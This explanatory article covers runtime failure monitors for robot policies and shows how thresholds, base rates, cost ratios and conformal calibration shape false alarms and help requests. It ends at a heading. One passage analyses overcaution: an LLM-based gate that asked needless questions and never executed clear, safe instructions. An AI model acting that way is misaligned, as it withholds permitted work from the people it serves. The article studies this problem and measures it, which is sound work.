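# False alarms, help requests and the operating cost of cautious robot monitors

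## What a robot monitor does and the two errors it can make

Many robots now follow a learned policy, a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into motor commands. Such a policy can handle many scenes that nobody programmed it for, but it also fails in scenes that look harmless, often with little warning. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a second piece of software that watches the running robot and decides at each step whether it may continue or must stop or ask a person for help. A monitor can interrupt a robot that is doing fine, or fail to flag one that is about to fail. How often it makes each error depends heavily on a single number that someone has to choose.

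### One alarm on a kitchen counter

A robot arm clearing a kitchen counter might be controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction such as "put the glass in the rack" and outputs a short burst of movements before looking again. If the glass slips from the gripper halfway to the rack, the arm may carry on and perform the placing movement with nothing in its hand. This is an ordinary way for such policies to fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports two policies that missed their grasp and still went on to the placing movement.

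A person watching would see the trouble at once. A monitor has to get it out of numbers, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found a simple way to do that. On the way from image to movement a VLA computes a long list of internal values, its activations. The researchers fitted a linear function to those values that estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They needed only successful demonstrations for this, since in a successful run the right answer is just the share of time left. While the robot works, the monitor compares the estimate with the schedule. If a successful run takes μ seconds on average, a share 1 − t/μ of the task should remain after t seconds, and the monitor's score is

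score(t) = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose the arm normally needs 20 seconds per glass. After 12 seconds, 0.4 of the job should remain. With the glass back on the counter, the estimate might be 0.75, which makes the score 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. An alarm goes off only when the score passes a threshold. If the engineers have set the threshold at 0.25, the alarm goes off now. An arm ahead of schedule has a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

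What happens next is a separate design choice. In Gu and colleagues' set-up, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over the controls. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has a kitchen example much like this one, with a fragile object in a bad grip, where the robot can pause, request human assistance or run an automatic recovery routine.

### Two errors, and the rates that count them

An out-of-domain condition is a situation that the robot's design, training and testing did not cover, such as a wet counter, a glass of a shape absent from the demonstrations, or a smeared camera lens. The monitor may or may not raise an alarm, and such a condition may or may not be present, so there are four possible outcomes.

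| | Robot out of domain or about to fail | Robot safe and on course to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Justified alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed detection | Uneventful operation |

A false alarm, then, is one without which the robot would have stayed safe and finished the job. (The left-hand column hides a difficulty, because a robot can be out of domain and still finish the job. More on that below.)

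The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless steps, runs or hours that contain an alarm, and it means very little without its unit. If a monitor errs on 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, 87% of harmless 200-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. Real errors cluster because neighbouring images look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 1%. Gu and colleagues count by the run, so a successful run becomes a false positive if it crosses the threshold at any moment. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a monitor acting on one step at a time flagged most successful runs. Adding up the score over a short window removed many of those alarms and delayed the justified ones only slightly.

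Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are justified. People easily confuse it with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put three monitors in series around a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network got about 20% of 2,212 test images wrong. Together the monitors caught roughly half of those errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. That is 39% of the images the network got right, which is the false-alarm rate. Alarm precision was 24%. All three percentages describe the same monitors on the same images, so someone selling the monitors could quote whichever they preferred.

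The help rate is the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks a person for help. It counts both justified and needless requests.

### What a stop costs and what a request costs

Stopping a robot usually takes up more time than the pause itself. *Preventive Measures*, a service page from the industrial arm maker Universal Robots, forbids automatic restarts. After a robot stop, a person must deliberately resume operation, and after a collision they must first remove the obstacle and check that everyone is out of the way. If the robot has to begin again from scratch, it also loses the work it had done. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost for simulated arms by assuming that one reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs, which is a guess and would differ in a factory. Under that assumption, even a flawless detector that spots every failure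 at the first instant could stop only 2.0–3.3% of the good runs before it cost more than leaving the robot alone. The response to an alarm matters as much as the cost of a reset. When the same alarms triggered a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

Stopping a robot can itself create a hazard. An arm that freezes mid-lift leaves its load hanging, and a delivery robot that freezes in a doorway blocks it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power generally makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a separate safety standard for such self-balancing industrial robots.

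A help request interrupts a person for a minute or so, and it often stops the robot too, because the robot has to wait for an answer. In December 2025 a blackout switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that late answers added to the congestion. The cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in the right order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could stall after an earthquake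 or during a fire, which would be worse.

### Moving the threshold and improving the score

Raise the threshold and the monitor interrupts fewer good runs, but it also misses more bad ones. Lower it and the reverse happens. Römer and colleagues tried three ways of setting thresholds on the same pair of scores, over five manipulation tasks:

| Failures detected | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|
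| 59% | 13% |
| 72% | 16% |
| 91% | 35% |

The move from the first row to the second looks favorable, since detection rises by 13 points and false alarms by only 3. From the second row to the third, both rise by 19 points. Whether this second trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure and of an interruption, which the scores don't measure.

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along this curve. Catching more failures at the same false-alarm rate requires a score that better separates failed runs from successful ones. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.0, and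 random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC is convenient, but it makes monitors look more useful than they are. It averages over all thresholds, including those at which the monitor would hardly ever let the robot finish a task. The progress monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.91 on whole simulated runs. When its threshold is set to give false alarms on 5% of good runs, it catches 64% of failures by the end of the run but only 19% by the halfway point, when it may still be possible to prevent damage.

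A high AUROC can also have a trivial cause. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000. The AUROC of one real monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers compared runs over the same early period.

### Novel scenes and coming failures

How well a monitor's score works depends largely on what it measures. One popular family of monitors measures novelty, or how far the current images lie from the training data, because networks do better on average on what they have seen. Gu and colleagues cite success rates of 80–90% for VLAs on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. An alarm on every unfamiliar task would therefore be false in 30–60% of cases, because the robot would have succeeded.

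In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed that the images a classifier gets right only partly overlap with the images that resemble its training data. One of their networks classified 94% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80% after the researchers had noticeably brightened them. If a monitor treated every brightened image as out of distribution, four in five of its alarms would be needless. The researchers also simulated a perfect novelty detector, using labels to identify the novel images, and measured how many of the network's errors it caught. Even when the novel images showed entirely unknown kinds of object, the median was below 93%, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. The detector caught a smaller share of the errors when the novel images were blurred or brightened.

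The same thing happens on robots. One novelty monitor that Römer and colleagues tested, which measures the distance to clusters of familiar images, flagged about 76% of the runs that went on to succeed. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues added mild noise to the test images, and their novelty monitor rejected practically all of them. The images were unusual, but the runway network would have read 68% of them correctly. An operator who answers such a call finds the robot doing its job in an odd-looking place and has nothing to do. The table's left-hand column hides this difficulty, because the alarm is justified if the monitor is scored on novelty but false if it is scored on what the robot needed. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argued for the second standard, the competence of the whole robot under unfamiliar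 conditions.

Novelty monitors do have a real argument in their favour. They learn from successful runs alone, and nobody wants to break a few hundred glasses to collect examples of failure. The progress score needs no failures either, though, and it travels better. On simulated tasks absent from the monitors' training, two monitors that looked only for unusual images dropped from AUROCs of about 0.88 to about 0.66, while the progress monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues went from 0.91 to 0.90. It has its own blind spots. On a real arm pouring coffee beans it managed 0.26, worse than a coin toss, perhaps because a few spilled beans barely change the image. (That figure rests on twenty runs. The same task came out at 0.84 in a different split of the training data, so neither number deserves much trust.)

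Another remedy is to require two kinds of evidence. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the images look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are scattered. This rule produced the 91% and 35% in the table above. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm on either sign alone caught every failure but interrupted 95% of the successful runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

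Suppose a good monitor goes to work. It detects 95% of out-of-domain runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless ones. That is a strong performance but a realistic one: in *OGAM* (2026), a monitor that tracks where a policy's attention falls stopped 87–100% of failing runs, depending on the policy, and 3–5% of successful ones. Suppose also that 1 run in 200 is out of domain and would go wrong without an alarm. This frequency is the base rate. Over 10,000 runs:

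- 50 runs are out of domain, and the monitor catches 0.95 × 50, or about 48.
- 9,950 runs are harmless, and the monitor interrupts 0.05 × 9,950, or about 498.

Of some 545 alarms, 48 are justified. Alarm precision is about 9%.

Nothing is wrong with the monitor. Harmless runs outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so a small share of them still swamps a large share of the rest. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

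alarm precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

and the base rate does most of the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, which is a sensible way to compare monitors. On such a test set the imaginary monitor's alarms would be right 95% of the time. At the 13.7% failure rate in one of the main experiments of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, they would be right 75% of the time. The better the robot gets at its job, the worse its alarms look.

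Catching all 50 bad runs would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of harmless runs instead would raise it to 32%, and the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5% for half of the alarms to be justified. At the 5% rate, if every alarm becomes a help request, the robot asks for help in about 5.5% of runs. An operator who answers every request will find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven, which is bound to affect how quickly they respond to the next one.

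## Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A monitor can be worth using even if it makes ten needless calls for every justified one. Suppose each needless call takes an operator one minute, and each missed failure takes half an hour longer to deal with than one the operator catches, because someone has to clean up broken glass. Over the 10,000 runs in the example above, the 498 needless calls take 498 minutes, while the 48 justified ones save about 1,440. Applying the same calculation to each decision separately gives a threshold.

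### The rule for two actions

Let p be the probability that the robot is in trouble, given what the monitor has computed. Let Q be the cost of a needless question, and M the extra cost of a miss, meaning what trouble costs when nobody steps in minus what it costs when somebody does. If the robot carries on, the expected cost is pM. If it asks, the expected cost is (1 − p)Q. It should therefore ask when

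pM > (1 − p)Q, which is the same as p > Q / (Q + M)

With Q = 1 minute and M = 30 minutes, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%, so the robot should ask for help even when it is 96% likely to be fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same logic to banking, where it can be rational to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The costs need not be in money (Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness). Only their ratio matters, so doubling both Q and M does not change the threshold. The ratio can change between tasks, however. If the arm is carrying a sponge, dropping it might be no worse than asking a needless question, and the threshold rises to 50%. A single threshold for the whole kitchen will therefore be too strict for sponges or too lax for glasses.

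Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy way to get M wrong. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used credit dataset. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. A robot monitor's designer would make the same mistake by counting the operator's minute as a cost when a call is needless but not when it is justified.

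The rule also applies to each alarm separately. In the example, 8.7% of alarms are justified, well above 3%, so the alarms are worthwhile as a group. But alarms that barely cross the threshold are probably justified less often than average. If only 1% of those are justified, the engineers should still raise the threshold.

The classical form of this idea is the reject option, which lets a pattern recogniser decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes passing the declined cases to a human expert, much as a robot would. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*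 (2020) works through c = 0.2 for two classes. The recogniser picks a class if its probability is above 80% and otherwise abstains, so it makes the same choice whether the winning class has 88% or 96%. A monitor likewise needs accurate probabilities only around its threshold, which is much easier than being accurate everywhere.

### Execute, ask or refuse

A robot that takes instructions from people can also refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the cost rule to this case for robots whose plans come from a language model. CATWAY is a gate, a monitor that judges an instruction before the robot acts on it. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop with three types of bolt. Other instructions are infeasible, because they need a tool the robot lacks, or unsafe, because they break a safety rule or come from someone with no authority to give them. Derner put a price on every combination:

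| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Execute** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| **Ask** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate estimates the probability of each condition, computes the expected loss of each action and takes the cheapest. Consider an instruction that must be either clear, with probability π, or unsafe, with probability 1 − π. The expected losses are:

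- execute: 20(1 − π)
- ask: π + 2(1 − π)
- refuse: 4π

Executing is better than asking when 20(1 − π) < π + 2(1 − π). Subtracting 2(1 − π) from both sides gives 18(1 − π) < π, so π must exceed 18/19, or 94.7%. This is the two-action rule with Q = 1 and M = 20 − 2 = 18. Refusing is better than asking when 4π < π + 2(1 − π), which simplifies to π < 2/5. The robot therefore asks when π is between 40% and 94.7%.

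The bar is lower when less is at stake. If the alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the robot executes above 5/6, and if it is "infeasible", above 2/3. With all four conditions in play, it executes only if

P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe)

### How CATWAY performed

Derner tested the gate in November 2026 with three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B). Each ran with and without a short reasoning step, giving six configurations. The models read a written scene description and a written instruction, and no robot moved, even in simulation. Derner fitted the gate's parameters on 432 household instructions and then froze them. The test sets were 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for two new robots (an arm in an assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot), and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation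 benchmark that other researchers wrote.

Three of the baselines use the model without labelled examples. With a plain prompt, the model chooses an action; a cost-aware prompt adds the loss table; and an unguarded agent writes a plan, whose first step counts as the decision. Two other baselines use the same household examples as CATWAY. One uses a rule similar to Chow's, acting on the most probable condition if its probability passes a single threshold. The other adapts KnowNo, a method that asks for help when more than one option remains plausible. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six configurations.

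| | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Single threshold | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| KnowNo-style rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Plain prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had significantly lower losses than the three untrained baselines in all 18 comparisons, but this fell to 9 of 18 for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. The low losses for the new robots mostly reflect easier instructions, since every method did better there. Outside the household, CATWAY had no significant advantage over the single threshold or the KnowNo-style rule. The KnowNo-style rule doesn't use the loss table, so using the table seems to have helped little for the new robots. CATWAY also needs eleven model answers per decision, while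 a prompt needs one.

The household and new-robot sets included 142 unsafe instructions, and CATWAY executed none of them in any configuration. In 852 decisions, the plain prompt executed only one and the cost-aware prompt five, so the counts are too small to separate the methods. For a single configuration, zero out of 142 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%. CATWAY had lower losses but also did less work, immediately executing 72% of the clear household instructions, against 92% for the plain prompt.

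### Caution that comes from the estimate

CATWAY asks the model to classify the instruction ten times, which gives a vote, and then to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on scales from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for estimating probabilities, combines the vote with the ratings to produce CATWAY's probabilities. Derner also tried a gate that used the vote alone, but it failed.

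The ten votes were unanimous for 74–98% of the household instructions used for fitting, depending on the configuration. Ten out of ten doesn't mean certainty, so the vote-only gate adds a small constant ν to the count of each condition. After ten votes for "clear",

P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and each other condition has probability ν / (10 + 4ν)

With these values, the rule for executing becomes 10 + ν > (5 + 2 + 18)ν, so the gate executes only if ν is below 10/24, or about 0.417. For Gemma without reasoning, the household data gave ν = 0.447. Even a unanimous vote then means only an 88.6% probability of "clear", which is too low to execute, so the gate never executed a clear instruction. The same happened with Haiku without reasoning.

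At 0.398, the next lower value Derner tried, the probability would have been 89.7% and Gemma's gate would have executed every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote. When Derner refitted ν on random resamples of the household data, 51% of the fits landed on the cautious side, where the robot never acts without asking.

The gate's caution was defensible for household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. For the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, so the gate's questions about those instructions were needless. Its mean loss there was 0.271, against 0.094 for the plain prompt with the same model. CATWAY executed all 42 instructions with the same model and loss table, because the ratings let it treat some unanimous votes as safer than others.

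A robot that asks too many questions may have sensible error costs but a crude estimate. Lowering the cost assigned to an unsafe action would reduce the questions without improving the estimate, and would also weaken the gate where caution was warranted. Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm a questioned instruction unchanged. A rising share would point to this kind of overcaution, though nobody has yet tested the indicator on a working robot.

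### What happens when the prices change

Because the loss table is separate from the probabilities, Derner could change a loss and recompute every decision without refitting anything. The next table varies the loss for executing an unsafe instruction. The second column gives the required probability of "clear" when the alternative is "unsafe". The third gives the number of vote-only gates whose fitted ν makes them question every unanimous "clear" vote. The losses are for the new robots.

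| Cost of unsafe execution | Execute above | Vote-only gates that always ask | Mean loss, CATWAY | Mean loss, vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0 of 6 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 88.9% | 0 of 6 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 94.7% | 2 of 6 | 0.052 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 98.0% | 3 of 6 | 0.061 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 5 of 6 | 0.091 | 0.224 |

When the penalty for unsafe actions rises, some actions that would have been executed lead to questions instead. Refusals stay the same because the penalty for refusing hasn't changed. With CATWAY's finer estimate, the shift is gradual. Each vote-only gate switches at a different penalty from executing every action with a unanimous "clear" vote to executing none of them.

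If every cost in the "ask" row doubles, the robot asks only when the probability of "clear" (against "unsafe") is between 67% and 89%, instead of between 40% and 94.7%. It executes some of the instructions it would previously have asked about and refuses others. If the costs triple, the robot never asks. It executes above 83% and refuses below. A company that makes its operators harder to reach may therefore get a robot that takes more risk with some instructions and is less useful with others.

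### Where do the costs and probabilities come from?

Derner calls the values in the loss table, including the 20, a preference. They were not measured, and Derner did not ask anyone who runs such a robot what values they would choose. People can reasonably disagree about how many needless questions are as bad as one refusal, especially when the person who answers the questions is not the one who gets hurt. Even in medicine, where outcomes are much better documented, reliable cost data are rarely available, and figures from one place and time may not hold in another, according to Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*.

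Rare, severe harms are the hardest to put a number on. If someone decides that scalding a child is as bad as a million needless questions, the robot should ask whenever the probability of scalding exceeds about one in a million, and no monitor can give meaningful probabilities that small. Even to show with 95% confidence that trouble occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases it lets through, a monitor would need about 3,000 such cases without an incident. A large enough weight on the harm makes the robot ask about everything. A flat prohibition, such as a speed limit near people, seems to suit such harms better than a number in a loss table.

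The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, so about 5% of the cases to which the monitor assigns 5% should turn out to be trouble. Many monitors don't output probabilities. The kitchen arm's progress score of 0.35 only means that the arm is behind schedule. Elkan recommends finding the cutoff by experiment when a classifier ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. For the arm, the cutoff would be the score at which about one run in 31 goes wrong. Finding it takes a fair number of recorded failures.

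Calibration also depends on the base rate. Probabilities that are correct on a test set in which half the runs fail will be far too high on a robot that rarely fails, for the same reason that its alarm precision drops. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, but it assumes that failures have become rarer and otherwise look the same, which is doubtful in out-of-domain conditions. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the training data support more than one prediction, from novel ones, where there are hardly any training data. Probabilities learned from familiar cases are least reliable in novel ones, which are the cases for which many robots have a monitor.

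### The price nobody stated

Defenders of the cost rule have a good reply to the complaint about prices: every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. If the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold t is optimal only when

M / Q = (1 − t) / t

An engineer who leaves the threshold at the default 50% treats a miss as no worse than an unnecessary question. Setting it at 5% means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary question.

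Wynants and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They price an unnecessary operation at 5 and the benefit of operating on a real cancer at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. In their data, the threshold that produced the fewest wrong classifications was 31%. It missed 12% of the cancers, against 2% at the lower threshold, though it also flagged 15% of the benign tumours instead of 39%. Minimising the number of errors sounds neutral, but it amounts to counting a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. (With perfectly calibrated probabilities, that criterion would have given 50%. The gap must come from imperfect calibration or chance.)

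The same reasoning works for a raw score if the engineers know the base rate. In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised the share of failures detected and the share of good runs interrupted by the same number of percentage points. With 199 good runs for every bad one, that move is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs more than 199 times as much as a needless interruption. At a failure rate of 13.7%, it has to cost only a little over six times as much. A team that keeps the same threshold as its robot improves is therefore implicitly assigning a higher cost to each missed failure.

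This reply shows that every threshold implies some ratio of error costs, but it doesn't help anyone find the right ratio. People may also be better at judging consequences than at assigning costs to errors. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive, then testing the model over a range of answers. For the kitchen arm, the question would be how many needless calls someone would accept to keep one glass from breaking. Most people could say "more than five and fewer than a hundred", which rules out any threshold above 17% or below 1%.

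A team can also limit one kind of error instead of putting a price on each. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) contrasts this method, the Neyman-Pearson approach, with minimising total cost. For example, engineers might allow the monitor to miss at most 5% of failures and then look for the setting with the fewest false alarms, or they might cap false alarms and catch as many failures as possible. Either limit is easier to agree on and to check than a price for a broken glass or a burned hand. However, it still implies a cost ratio that changes with the robot's failure rate, so it is worth working out that ratio before the robot goes into service.

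## Calibrating a monitor to a chosen false-alarm rate

A team might limit false alarms instead of putting a price on them, for example by allowing its monitor to interrupt at most 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. Keeping to that limit is harder than it sounds because the monitor checks the robot hundreds of times per run, and a single alarm stops the run.

### Five hundred chances to be wrong

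A monitor with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step will interrupt about 39% of harmless 500-step runs if its errors are independent (1 − 0.999^500). To interrupt only 10% of those runs, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 4,700 steps.

At a given false-alarm rate per step, the share of harmless runs in which the robot stops depends on how strongly the false alarms cluster. If they all fell in the same few runs, as few as 0.1% of harmless runs would contain one. If no run had more than one, the share would be 50%. The limit on false alarms therefore has to apply to whole runs.

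### A threshold from ranked runs

Conformal prediction finds such a threshold from examples. Engineers collect successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor, compute the score at every step and keep each run's highest score. With 99 runs and a 10% false-alarm limit, they set the threshold at the tenth highest of these scores.

Now the robot completes another successful run. If it comes from the same process as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/100. In general, with n calibration runs and a chosen false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n numbers, where

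k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than n, there are too few runs to guarantee the false-alarm limit. A 10% limit requires at least 9 successful runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

The argument rests on one assumption, exchangeability: the order in which the runs happened carries no information, so the new run could just as well have been one of the old ones. It assumes nothing about the quality of the score. A monitor that drew random numbers would also keep its false alarms to 10% of successful runs, and it would catch about 10% of the failures. (The KnowNo-style rule in Derner's comparison applies the same ranking idea to a planner's options.)

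The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lax. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 5% and 17% for 95% of calibration sets. With 19 runs, the range is about 1% to 26%.

### Letting the threshold follow the run

A constant threshold works poorly when scores drift during a run. One of the two detectors in *SAFE* adds a value to its score at every step, so the score can only rise. A constant threshold must then be higher than the final scores of most successful runs, and when a robot fails early, its score may take a long time to reach that threshold.

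Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes one way to build it. The researchers pad the successful calibration runs to equal length by repeating the final score, and split them into two groups. The first group, 30% of the runs, gives the average score μ(t) at each step and a typical spread σ(t), which is the largest distance from the average once the most extreme runs are set aside. For each run in the second group, they then compute a single number, its largest upward deviation measured in units of spread:

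D = the maximum over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

They rank these numbers and pick a cutoff h, so that a share of about α lies above it. The threshold at step t is

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h · σ(t)

Each run again contributes one number to a ranking, so the argument about the hundredth run still works and the limit still applies to whole runs.

Suppose successful runs average a score of 2 at step 100, with a spread of 1, and a score of 8 at step 400, with a spread of 2. If h is 1.5, the threshold is 3.5 at step 100 and 11 at step 400. A score of 5 at step 100 would then trigger an alarm, while a constant threshold of 11 would let the robot continue.

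### SAFE on familiar and new tasks

Gu and colleagues applied this method to the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. In simulation, the policies attempted each of the ten long manipulation tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark 50 times. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of runs, π0 in 85% and π0-FAST in 60%. A reproduction of π0 attempted eight tasks in a second simulator, SimplerEnv. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

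The detectors are small neural networks that compute a score from the policy's activations, adding less than a millisecond per step. They are trained on successful and failed runs from some tasks, then tested on the remaining tasks to see whether they transfer. The table gives the AUROC of the version that adds up its scores.

| Policy and setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
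| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The average over the simulated new tasks is 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best rival method. The drop on the real arm is the worrying result, because a general-purpose policy is meant to handle new tasks on real arms.

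To judge the timing of the alarms, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. With the false-alarm limit at 15%, the detector often raised its alarm before that moment. For π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector is presumably responding to the task or the starting scene, and a person who answered the alarm would find nothing to correct yet.

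### What the limit covers

Calibrating a monitor on successful runs guarantees that if the next successful run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, the probability that its score ever crosses the threshold is at most α. This guarantee does not cover missed detections, because the calibration uses no failed runs.

The chosen false-alarm rate, α, does not by itself determine how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how often the robot fails. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which is easy to misread. An alarm at α = 10% does not mean a 90% chance of failure.

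The limit also holds only on average over tasks. If a robot divides its time equally between ten tasks, the monitor could interrupt every successful run of one task and none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 10%. Someone working beside the robot on that one task would reasonably think the monitor was broken.

The condition about the same process is the most demanding one. Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. None of the rival methods kept to it consistently either. (There is also a smaller problem on the familiar tasks. The researchers chose the detectors' settings on the same runs they used for calibration, which could make the thresholds slightly too low for fresh runs.)

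### Calibrating on failures instead

Engineers can apply the same ranking to failed runs, in which case the guarantee limits missed detections instead of false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this for a driver warning system and for robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They tuned the warnings so that less than a share ε of unsafe situations would occur without an alert, and showed that as few as 1/ε examples can suffice, or about 20 for a 5% limit. Their method includes a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, where failures do no physical harm.

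Luo and colleagues' method does not limit the false-alarm rate. They observed a low rate in their two applications, but if the score doesn't separate failures from successes well, the only threshold that catches 95% of failures may interrupt nearly every run.

A team with both kinds of example can check whether its score is good enough to meet both limits. Suppose that on the kitchen arm, the threshold must be at least 0.30 to limit false alarms to 10% and at most 0.22 to limit misses to 5%. No threshold meets both limits, so the team has to improve the score or relax a limit. If the miss limit allowed thresholds up to 0.35, any threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 would work.

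### Fixed, constant and time-varying thresholds

The effect of the thresholding method depends on the policy. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares a fixed threshold of 0.5, a constant conformal threshold and a time-varying one on the same detector's scores. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The results below are for LIBERO-10 tasks absent from training, averaged over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. The last two columns are rough estimates for π0, calculated from two published accuracy figures. They assume that about 84% of runs on these tasks succeeded, the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

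| Threshold | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Good runs interrupted, π0 | Failures caught, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79% | 71% | about 28% | about 69% |
| Constant, conformal | 83% | 70% | about 2% | about 43% |
| Time-varying, conformal | 83% | 89% | about 7% | about 85% |

For OpenVLA, the two conformal thresholds work equally well, and on familiar tasks the fixed threshold does about as well as they do. For π0, the conformal curve catches about twice as many failures as the conformal constant and interrupts only a few more successful runs. The averages cover just three repetitions, and the π0 results for the constant and fixed thresholds varied by about ten points between repetitions, but the gap between the curve and the constant is large enough to take seriously.

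In the first two rows, the balanced accuracies for π0 differ by less than a point, but one threshold interrupts more than a quarter of the good runs and the other interrupts almost none.

### Earlier alarms and more of them

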